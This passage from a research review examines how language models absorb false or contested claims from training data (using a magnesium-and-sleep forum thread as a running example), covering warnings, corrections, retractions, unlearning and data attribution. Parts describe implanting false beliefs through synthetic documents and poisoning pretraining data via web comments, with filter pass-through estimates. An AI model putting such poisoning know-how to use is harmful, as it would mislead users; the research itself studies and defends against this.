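Style is a poorer guide when a question is contested. Research papers and medical sites may disagree about magnesium in equally formal language. A model that prefers formal text would then favour neither side among the experts, but it could still favour a technical forum post over a casual objection. The model might have learned this preference from settled topics, where formal text usually agrees with the rest of the web, and could carry it over to questions where that agreement doesn't exist. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that consistent support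 from common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could mislead models in a similar way.

None of these experiments changes only how confident a claim sounds. Li's newspaper and social media texts differ in vocabulary and structure, the tags have no tone, and Slocum's everyday-language version still asserts the false claim. The closest evidence is Slocum's finding that documents work better when they state a claim directly. Confident posts usually do that, but directness may help by making the claim clearer rather than by making the author seem surer of it.

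A suitable experiment would train separate copies of a model on the same claim in four kinds of post, which combine a confident or neutral tone with technical or everyday language. A language model could easily produce these posts. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) used one to rewrite false claims in six styles, including separate "Confident Language" and "Technical Language" versions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls for separating a source's authority from the persuasiveness of its writing, but in text that models read while answering rather than during training.

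In a test of tone alone, the neutral posts would have to make the same claim as the confident ones. "Magnesium may improve sleep" is a weaker claim than "magnesium improves sleep", so a model that learned both sentences equally well would still give different answers. Researchers would have to compare "magnesium improves sleep" with the same statement plus a phrase such as "there is no question about it", and test hedges like "may" separately.

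## Warnings, corrections and retractions in training data

People can respond to a false claim on the web by attaching a warning to it, publishing a correction elsewhere, or taking it down. The objection in the magnesium thread falls between the first two, because it is on the same page as the claim but in a separate comment. Researchers have studied how models learn from text after each kind of response, though mostly with material unlike a forum thread.

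### Warnings attached to the false text

Slocum and colleagues added warnings to the synthetic documents they used to implant false claims. In one version, every document opened with a sentence saying it was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. In another, the same sentence came with a summary of the false account that identified the false parts.

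Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as the false law of gravity. They had little or no effect on subtle claims or on false versions of past events. A more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. When the researchers trained on chats instead of documents, with a warning in either the user's message or the assistant's reply, belief again fell only for egregious claims.

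When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the text was false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training, or do notice the warning and absorb the content anyway. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. The original Llama model also rated most of the documents without warnings as highly synthetic, but still learned from them. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the implanting method made no difference either.

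The training objective may partly explain this. A warning that a document is false doesn't indicate which false statement comes next, so to predict the documents about cakes well, the model still has to learn that they give the temperature as 450°F. Nothing in the training confines that association to documents with warnings.

Instructing the model to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on chats that began with the false account, a label calling it false, and an instruction to treat it as true during the conversation. When tested without these instructions, the model did not believe the claim, whatever its grade. The same approach worked less well in documents, where it prevented belief in egregious claims but only reduced belief in others. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary truthful answers.

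A simpler possibility is that the model could produce the replies by copying the false account from the instructions, so training had less to store in the weights. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the more detailed warning also summarised the false account and worked far less well.

Few web pages tell readers to pretend, but many identify a text as fiction or quote an expert who rejects a claim. In informal fine-tuning experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that adding a plain statement that a document was false had little effect. Added text of roughly the same length reduced belief significantly when it attributed the document to a known fiction author or had a credible expert call it false. The suggested reason is that the models had already been trained on these kinds of text. This is preliminary work by one person, but it is the closest available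 evidence on rebuttals within the training text.

Rewriting a false passage may work better than putting a warning on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a small model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The models claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected ones and 1 of 36 after neutral text. But half of the answers after training on the corrected posts still gave a wrong number of people charged, about as many as after the false posts.

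### Whether the later statement wins

If the correction is in a separate document, a model may train on it before or after the claim. A model that kept track of the order could in principle favour the newer statement.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that models keep some record of training order. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each about a different set of people with invented names. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether a name came from the first stage or the last. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even for names it had not been trained on.

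When the researchers trained the model again on an earlier stage, the names from that stage moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. The record therefore mainly reflects the latest exposure, not the first. But training three times as long on one stage also moved its names towards that end, so a frequently repeated claim might look recent even if it isn't.

This record may be of little use in pretraining, where developers usually shuffle the documents. The classifier did no better than chance when the researchers mixed all six sets of names from the start. When they mixed the sets only after the six stages, some of the record remained after 30 more passes through the data, though the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%. The model could learn to report which of two stages a name came from, with about 80% accuracy, but the researchers did not show that it uses this information without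 special training. They left contradictory statements to future work, so the study doesn't show that a later correction would override an earlier claim.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* tested whether later training could correct false claims. The researchers taught small models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then trained some of them on the true capitals and others on text that didn't mention the affected countries. Without the true statements, the false answers persisted, and in one experiment they increased from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. After training on the true statements, the models preferred the correct capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons.

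The researchers also tested whether the models could use the corrected facts. In a guessing game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice from eight cities. Models that had learned false capitals and then been corrected found the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same correction without first learning the false capitals found it 88.4% of the time.

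This resembles continued influence, but the corrected models had apparently lost the ability to answer this kind of question. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. The false belief did not cause their poor decisions, since they ended up with the false capital in only 25 of 825 games.

The loss was also specific to training in which false statements had replaced the true ones. On the web, false statements usually appear alongside true ones. When the researchers trained models on both, correction left game accuracy at 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before. The corrected models still showed a trace of the false claim. When told to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for models that had never learned it.

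These experiments all put the correction last. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) keeps the facts in pretraining the same and varies only their order, to see how this affects the difficulty of changing a fact later. This design could separate the effect of order from that of content, but nobody appears to have applied it to claims and their corrections.

### Old versions of corrected pages

A website's owner may correct a page without correcting the copies in training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured which month's versions each model predicted best and called that month the model's effective cutoff.

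The version of a source that a model predicted best was often much older than the model's official cutoff. The training data of the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best predicted versions from 2019. The training data of another model, FalconRW, excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still learned Wikipedia text that other sites had copied. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lag to old material in new Common Crawl releases and to near-copies that deduplication missed.

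These models are now old, but the cause remains. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, shrank from 786 million documents to 111 million when its developers removed exact copies. Removing exact copies can leave both a page and its corrected version in the data, unless a further step removes near-copies, as for Olmo 3. The developers also set their extraction software to leave out comments, so a reader's correction below an article would probably be lost while the article remained.

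A model that has learned both an old statement and a newer one may still give the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a company's new chief executive. When asked who holds the post, the models favoured the former holder in 53 to 54% of cases. Often they hadn't learned the newer name well enough to produce it. In 4 to 10% of the cases where they had, they gave the old name by default and the new one when the question included a date.

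Putting a date at the start of the prompt restored the newer name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. The figure is this high partly because the researchers had selected cases in which a date made the newer name win. They suspect older facts have an advantage because more text mentions them, but they tested this only indirectly.

Newer models have the same problem. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asked 16 models about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. For places whose changes the models had learned, 12 of them gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so 6 to 70% of the time. The study mentions the amount of older text as a possible reason but did not measure training data.

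Adding a date helps with outdated facts because the old answer was once true. It would help less with a claim that was never true. If no trial ever settled the magnesium question, the first comment was already wrong when its author posted it, so asking for the position "as of 2026" wouldn't clearly favour the correction.

Web search does not always supply the current version of a page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that OpenAI's search assistant answered about 60% of follow-up questions from the old version of a changed page, even though the service had just fetched the new one. Anthropic's assistant never used the old version.

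### What models know about retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes a separate notice. The paper's claims remain in news stories, blog posts and other papers.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the models should have been more likely to know about these retractions than about most others.

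| Model | Retracted papers that it called retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

All three models recognised the same 14 papers. Independent guessing at these rates would have produced less than one such case, so the models had evidently learned something about those papers. Their explanations were much less reliable. Gemma 3 correctly said that a journal had retracted a well-known superconductivity paper, but it gave data fabrication as a reason, which was not in the official notice.

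Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals published by MDPI. Given the full texts, the models wrongly classified papers as retracted 55 times and correctly classified them as not retracted 48,977 times, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Given only titles and abstracts, they produced 28 false alarms. But nearly half of the full-text replies were unusable because they contained no answer or did not follow the required format.

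The controls are also less famous than the retracted papers. A model that labeled some famous, controversial papers as retracted, but no obscure ones, would score well on both sets. Famous papers that are still valid would have been a stricter test.

The test may also underestimate the models' knowledge. Many wrong answers cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that the models had searched the supplied text instead of recalling anything. Explicitly prompting them to recall news about the paper might have produced more correct answers. The models also couldn't make up for missing knowledge by judging the papers themselves. In a follow-up test, Gemma 3 reported "clear errors" in at least 97% of each journal's papers.

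Thelwall suggests that models may fail to retain most retractions, or may store them without connecting them to the paper's title and abstract. The connection to the paper's claims is probably even weaker. Suppose a journal retracts a trial which found that magnesium improves sleep. The notice gives the paper's title and the reasons for the retraction but may not repeat the finding, which appears on a hundred other pages that don't give the title.

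A question about whether magnesium improves sleep resembles those hundred pages much more than it resembles the notice. To use the notice, the model would have to connect the finding to the trial and the trial to its retraction. It learns only the second connection from the notice, which may be worded in terms unrelated to the question.

A retraction doesn't prove that a claim is false, since other trials might support it. On a contested question, a model should respond to a retraction by counting less evidence for one side, which takes more than recognising that the paper is no longer valid. Thelwall tested only whether models recognised this, not whether they treated the papers' findings as true.

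### Removing the claim

Deleting a false page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, and retraining a large model from scratch without the page is very expensive. A cheaper alternative is unlearning, in which developers train the existing model further to stop giving particular answers.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether training can make a model forget single claims from research papers. One of their three datasets contains 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024. For each claim, they wrote questions in several formats, such as true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets with different wordings. They then trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, scores should have fallen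 on both sets.

The general aim is to minimise

E_forget[ln *p*(*a* | *q*)] − λ E_keep[ln *p*(*a* | *q*)],

where *p*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of answer *a* to question *q*, and E is an average over questions. The first term makes the unwanted answers less probable. The second protects answers that the model should keep, and λ sets the balance between them.

The table gives some results for the retracted papers, as percentages of exactly correct answers. Gradient difference applies the formula above fairly directly. The preference method treats the old answers as ones to avoid and protects the others.

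| Model and training | Question set A | Question set B | Facts from cited papers | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| Gradient difference on set A | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Gradient difference on set B | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference on set A | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
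| Preference method on set A | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Forgetting was mostly limited to the wordings used in training. Training Olmo 3 on set A halved its score on that set but lowered its score on set B by only six points. Paul and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular patterns of text more than the claims behind them. This is unsurprising, since the formula lowers the probability of an answer only for the questions in the forget set.

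The table has exceptions. Training Olmo 3 on set B also lowered its score on set A considerably, and the preference method made Llama 3 fail on both sets. But in these cases the models also lost facts from cited papers, and Llama 3's score on the general knowledge test fell by almost 14 points. The methods could make a model forget a retracted claim more broadly, but only while also damaging its other knowledge.

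The researchers kept only questions that Olmo 3 could answer consistently, so the high scores before unlearning don't show how many retracted claims models treat as true in general. Scores after unlearning are also hard to interpret, because a model that has retained nothing can still get some true-or-false and multiple-choice questions right by chance.

For a contested question, removal might be the wrong aim even if it worked perfectly. Someone who asks about magnesium is better served by learning from a model that the journal withdrew the retracted trial than by getting an answer from a model with no information about it.

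### Comparison with the human pattern

People often still rely on a claim when they remember a correction to it. Similarly, the models in Slocum's experiments learned claims from documents that they could identify as false.

But the evidence for people and models isn't equivalent. Participants in the warehouse experiment had to remember the correction after they finished reading. Slocum's models recognised the warnings when the researchers asked about the documents, which doesn't show that the trained models recalled them when answering questions about cakes. A model may have learned the claim without learning to connect it with the warning.

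In the average human experiment, corrections remove most of the effect of a false claim, whereas the warnings had almost no effect on models' belief in plausible claims. But later training on true statements nearly always restored a model's direct answers. These results don't show that models are generally easier or harder to correct than people.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the number in the false posts. The others gave different numbers, such as 13 or 133. The paper compares this to human memory, in which the gist of a message outlasts details such as exact figures. A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Posts that mentioned arrests for arson produced the false story in 58% of answers, even when the posts gave the correct number, 24.

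The similarity between people and models doesn't show that it has the same cause in both. The researchers didn't measure anything in the models that corresponds to a gist memory, and a model could learn a short phrase about arson more easily than a number for some other reason. For both people and models, a correction that fixes only the number may leave the false story in place.

### A reply in the same thread

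No published experiment appears to have trained models on forum threads with and without a reply that corrects a false claim. The warnings in Slocum's experiments came before the false text, appeared in every document and referred to training data, which forum users rarely mention. A correcting reply, by contrast, comes after the claim, from another person, and often gives a reason.

A correction's position matters because a model predicts each token only from the text before it. The objection, four comments later, therefore does not affect how well the model predicts the first magnesium comment. It can influence the model only when the model trains on the objection itself. A warning at the top could lead the model to treat the claim differently, but even that made little difference for plausible claims.

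The objection might still teach the model that people dispute claims about this trial, which would lower its confidence when someone asks about magnesium. Or it might teach the model only that an objection tends to follow such a claim in a thread. The model would then write a convincing objection when shown the first comment but still repeat the claim when asked a plain question.

Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on the same claims with no reply, with a reply in the thread, and with the reply on a separate page. They could also compare a flat denial with a reply that explains why nobody can find the trial. For contested claims, the most useful comparison would be between a reply that calls the claim false and one that says the published trials disagree, because Slocum and colleagues tested only warnings that said "false".

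## Tracing answers to web documents and measuring what forums contribute

Data attribution traces a model's answer back to the training documents that contributed to it. The experiments described so far work in the other direction, starting with a text and testing what a model learns from it. If a chatbot says that a big trial showed years ago that magnesium helps people sleep, attribution could in principle show whether the magnesium thread contributed to that answer. No published study appears to have traced an answer on a contested scientific question to forum posts. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on simple facts, such as the country an orchestra comes from, and even these are hard to trace.

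A page that agrees with a model's answer didn't necessarily shape it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish contributive attribution (determining how training data shaped a model's behaviour) from corroborative attribution (looking for sources that support an output). A web search might turn up many pages that support the magnesium answer, including some the model never trained on.

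### Retraining without the thread

The ideal test is to train the model twice, once on all the data and once on everything except the thread, and compare the answers:

effect = *p*(answer | all the data) − *p*(answer | all the data except the thread).

Two training runs on identical data also give slightly different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the documents. Researchers would have to repeat both runs several times and compare averages. The effect of five short comments among trillions of tokens would probably be much smaller than the differences between runs.

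This test takes too much computation for large models anyway. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions need hundreds of retraining runs. Removing a lot of text at once is more practical. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) removed whole categories of sources from the pretraining data and measured the effect. A test like this could show what forums contribute as a group, but not what a single post contributes.

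### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate a document's effect from a single trained model. A common form of the score is

influence(*d*, *a*) = ∇L(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*),

where *d* is the training document and *a* is the answer. L is the prediction penalty, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(*d*) is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, showing how quickly the penalty on the document would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(*a*) is the same kind of list for the answer. The Hessian, H, records how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, plays down changes to the weights that would make the model worse at predicting the rest of its training data. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

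A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable. With *n* training documents, removing this one should raise the penalty on the answer by about the score divided by *n*.

In a toy model with two weights, the gradient might be (2, 1) for the answer and (3, −1) for the document. If the training penalty has a curvature of 1 in both directions, the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If other training text fixes the first weight firmly, raising the curvature in that direction to 10, the score falls to 6/10 − 1 = −0.4, and the same document counts against the answer.

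In the magnesium thread, the four comments that assert the claim would push the weights towards the chatbot's answer, and the objection would probably push them away from it. The standard score combines the effects of everything on the page, so the thread could get a low score even if the first comment had a strong effect.

The formula is exact only under conditions that language models don't meet, such as a training penalty with a single lowest point that training has reached. It also takes too much computation to use directly. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces H with something simpler. TracIn, an older method, leaves H out and multiplies the gradients at several saved copies of the model.

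### Keyword search against influence scores

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts. They fine-tuned Google's mT5 on sentences that included facts it hadn't already learned, so they knew which sentences were the source of each new fact. They then tested whether attribution methods ranked those sentences above others.

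The researchers compared them with BM25, a standard keyword search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the first correct document. A perfect score is 1, and a method that always ranked the first correct document second would score 0.5.

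BM25 scored 0.78 on real facts, compared with 0.68 for the best attribution method, which combined gradients with the model's internal representations. The attribution method scored lower even in an easy version of the task, where the methods ranked only a few hundred candidates that included all the correct ones. On invented facts, worded so that queries and sources shared fewer words, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

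Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides the shared wording, why attribution did worse on real facts. The model may have already partly learned a fact, leaving little to learn from the sentence, which they call saturation. The pretraining data also contained similar sentences, which may have spread the influence over many documents and left each with a weak signal. Both problems would affect a popular claim about magnesium.

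Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied attribution to a whole pretraining run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, then scored all 365 million passages for each of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compares compressed gradients, which took up 87 terabytes, and adjusts for passages whose gradients are large.

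They judged each method by whether it found passages that state the fact and whether the passages it found affect the model. To test the effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
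|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding statements of a fact, but training on the passages that TrackStar found raised the answer's probability about 2.5 times as much. The training test favours TrackStar because TrackStar uses gradients, which are a natural way to predict the result of one training step. The test also measures what would change the finished model, which may differ from what shaped it during pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that text on science and technology gains influence later in pretraining, so an estimate at one point may not hold at another.

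### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

A document that states a fact may not change the model, for instance because the model had already learned that fact, while other documents can make an answer more probable without stating it. Chang and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia sentences known to state each fact. Training on one of these sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar selected.

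Their examples show how this can happen. The model correctly said that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, but the top-ranked passage was a listing for a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. For the claim that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a professor with the same first name. Such passages may strengthen general associations, such as between a name and a country. Others are just noise, like the advertisement for a gaming podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

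Wrong answers were even harder to trace to a document that states them. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and TrackStar found a passage supporting its answer for only 28.5% of these. Many of those answers were actually right, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the expected answer was "comedian". In most other cases, the top passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

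A chatbot could likewise say that a big trial settled the magnesium question without learning this from any post about magnesium. Thousands of pages make the same claim about other health questions, and the model might have learned the pattern from them. A search for posts that state the magnesium claim would miss those pages.

Chang and colleagues also found that as models got larger and training progressed, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact. Tracing may therefore give more intuitive results in today's best models, though these are much larger than the model they studied.

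### Checking the methods by removing documents

Jiao and colleagues designed DATE-LM to make keyword search less useful and to test some of the results by retraining. They fine-tuned models on short factual statements and, for 20 pairs of names, replaced the correct name with a false one in half of the relevant examples, changing Nissan to IBM, for instance. The attribution methods then had to find the altered examples behind the models' false answers.

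The researchers also removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each name, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the false answer. They had selected only test questions to which the models gave the false answer before removal, so the starting rate was 100%. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Altered examples found in the top 50 | False answers after removal and retraining |
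|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 31.3% | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| LESS, another gradient method | 49.1% | 23.0% |
| Plain gradient product | 22.6% | 32.5% |

Gradient similarity did best on both measures. Comparing internal representations found almost as many of the altered examples, but removing the examples it ranked highest left far more false answers. The plain gradient product did worse than keyword search.

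In the two smaller models, the best gradient methods also beat BM25 on both measures, but by a smaller margin after retraining. Jiao and colleagues do not report results from retraining with randomly chosen examples removed, so the differences between methods are more informative than the drop from 100%.

They also reran a version of the 2022 benchmark, and BM25 again found far more of the sentences that state each fact. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its top 50 included 86.6% of them, compared with 3.6% for LESS. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten and retrained the model, it got 39.3% of the facts right without BM25's choices and only 29.3% without those of LESS. Retraining gives stronger evidence than a single training step that the most influential documents need not be the ones that state a fact.

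### Why no single post gets the credit

Suppose that 1,000 posts say a trial settled the magnesium question and 250 say that no trial did. A learner that copied these frequencies would give the claim a probability of 0.8. Removing one of the 1,000 posts would lower the probability to 999/1,249, a drop of only 0.00016. Adding up this drop for all 1,000 posts gives 0.16, but removing them all together would lower the probability by the full 0.8. Matlin and colleagues likewise warn that adding up the scores of single documents doesn't give the effect of the group.

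Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and varied how many differently worded documents taught each fact. If *N* documents taught a fact, an attribution method's score was the share of those documents it ranked in its top *N*.

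As *N* rose from 1 to 50, the score of a method called TRAK fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The score of EK-FAC, which approximates H more closely, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score about 0.02 at every *N*, so a change in the chance baseline doesn't explain these drops. The other gradient methods scored poorly at every *N*.

The researchers then added as many distractors as there were real sources, using documents that had the same format as the test questions but described irrelevant functions. TRAK's score fell to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. Web pages about magnesium for cramps, or melatonin for sleep, could be similar distractors for a question about magnesium and sleep. BM25 did well in all these tests, but mainly because each fact had distinctive words. Posts repeating a popular health claim have no such words to distinguish them.

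Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few words in a document teach the fact, and the standard score dilutes them with all the others. Those words also produce weak gradients once the model has learned to expect them. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to a token, then

∇L = (1 − *p*) ∇L′, where L′ = −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of what it would be with L′. The researchers therefore used L′ and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. These two changes raised six methods' average scores across all the tests by 35 to 72 percentage points. L′ also helped on the 2022 benchmark, where removing TRAK's top documents and retraining lowered accuracy by 40% with L′ and 8% without it.

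These fixes make tracing a repeated claim look more feasible. Scoring tokens separately might also help distinguish the first magnesium comment from the objection on the same page, although each token's score still depends on the text before it. So far, the tests have covered only one-token answers in fine-tuned models, and none of the facts had a disputed alternative version.

The choice of method also affects which post an answer is traced to. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal representations, text similarity or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents, but methods of different kinds agreed little. If one method traces an answer to the magnesium thread and another traces it to a supplement shop, neither result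 is convincing without a retraining test.

Whole documents may be the wrong unit to remove. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues, who looked for the training text behind a small model's toxic output. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most a tenth, while penalising particular groups of words during training reduced it four- to tenfold.

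### How much forum text is in the training data

Forum posts can shape a model through pretraining only if developers leave them in the data. Wettig and colleagues assigned 8.3% of tokens to comment sections, but that figure also includes discussion forums, because the language model that labelled the pages often could not clearly distinguish the two. Question-and-answer forums are a separate category, so the total for forum-like text is higher. The mix of formats that the researchers estimated would give the best results on the MMLU knowledge test contained more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums. Developers who care about such tests therefore have a reason to include forum answers.

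The average is a poor guide to any one topic. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) traced the sources of medical abbreviations in Dolma, an open training collection. Patient forums typically supplied only 1 or 2% of the documents for an abbreviation, but 56% for "BM" meaning breast milk and 61% for "Abx" meaning antibiotics. Forums could also supply a large share of the documents on sleep and supplements, since people often discuss them online, but nobody appears to have measured this.

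Filters also affect which comments remain. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the collection's developers removed Reddit comments that were shorter than 500 characters, had fewer than three votes, or had been deleted by users or moderators. They also excluded 26,123 banned or adult forums. The length rule would remove most one-sentence claims about magnesium and most one-sentence corrections. The voting rule could remove a correction but keep the popular claim it answers, because corrections are often replies, and the developers note that comments deep in a thread tend to score lower.

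Reddit has also influenced which other web pages developers keep. *AboutMe* (2024) lists a filter that favours pages resembling those Reddit users had linked to. The filter was used for an older collection called the Pile.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often text in web comments would reach a training collection. They were studying deliberate manipulation, but the measurement is also informative about ordinary comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of the pages with short test texts, and processed the copies much as Olmo 3's developers had processed their web data.

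Text extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, or 5.5% in all. The estimated share of crawled pages whose comments would reach the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Real comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%, which would give about 0.18% if extraction kept them equally often.

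Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% figure for comments with Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data, which is only 0.067% of documents. The comparison probably understates the share of comments, because the 0.13% is a proportion of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a proportion of the documents left after filtering. The 0.13% also isn't comparable with Wettig's 8.3%, which counts tokens in a cleaned collection and includes whole forums. Graf's scan looked for known comment systems, so it may have missed forums that use other software.

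### Disputed medical claims in open training data

Some researchers have matched health answers to web pages without estimating how much the pages influenced the answers. *RELIANCE* (2026) searched open web data for exact matches of ten or more words from GPT-4o's answers about reproductive health. Most matches came from health blogs, Wikipedia, news organisations and businesses selling products, and few came from medical authorities such as the Mayo Clinic. The researchers caution that a match does not show that the page caused the answer. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, so the model may not have been trained on some of these pages.

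Jia and colleagues came closer to answering the question about forums by using models with open training data. They chose 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and searched three training collections for documents that mention both parts of a claim close together. GPT-4o then judged whether a sample of these documents supported or opposed the claim. In Dolma, one of the three collections, an estimated 46,000 documents supported the link between vaccines and autism, or 31% of those that took a side. The share was 61% for the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 66% for the claim that magnets help with arthritis.

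The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with few from research papers or forums for clinicians. If the same is true of magnesium, a supplement shop or a blog may be a more likely source of the claim than a forum thread.

None of the three models with open training data denied the claims about fluoride and magnets, which had the highest proportions of supporting documents. But across all 12 claims, a model's tendency to support a claim correlated only weakly with the proportion of supporting documents (0.28) and with their estimated number (−0.20). These figures fit the idea that proportion matters more than number when documents conflict, but with so few claims, both could easily be due to chance.

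Jia and colleagues left influence functions to future work, so they don't know which documents shaped the answers. The Facebook experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* shows that social media posts can change a model's answers when researchers train the model on them, but it doesn't show that such posts shaped the answers of any existing chatbot.

Most of Jia's claims also concern settled questions, where a supporting document is likely to be a poor source. But the documents that support magnesium would include published trials as well as forum posts. To show that forums had made a model overconfident, researchers would have to separate the effect of the posts from that of the trials, for example by removing only the posts and retraining the model.

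## Claims read at answer time, in prompt experiments and in the case of an invented disease

Researchers can study a claim's effect much more easily when the claim is in the prompt, because they then know what the model has just read. They could show a model the magnesium thread, change a single comment or username, and compare the answers. Such results apply only to text the model reads when answering, not to text in its training data.

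### Whose account a model follows

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on facts about fictional people, products and places. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed table A to one invented source and table B to another. They measured

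preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources).

If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.65 when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any effect of A's content. Showing the tables in both orders also balanced out the models' bias towards one position.

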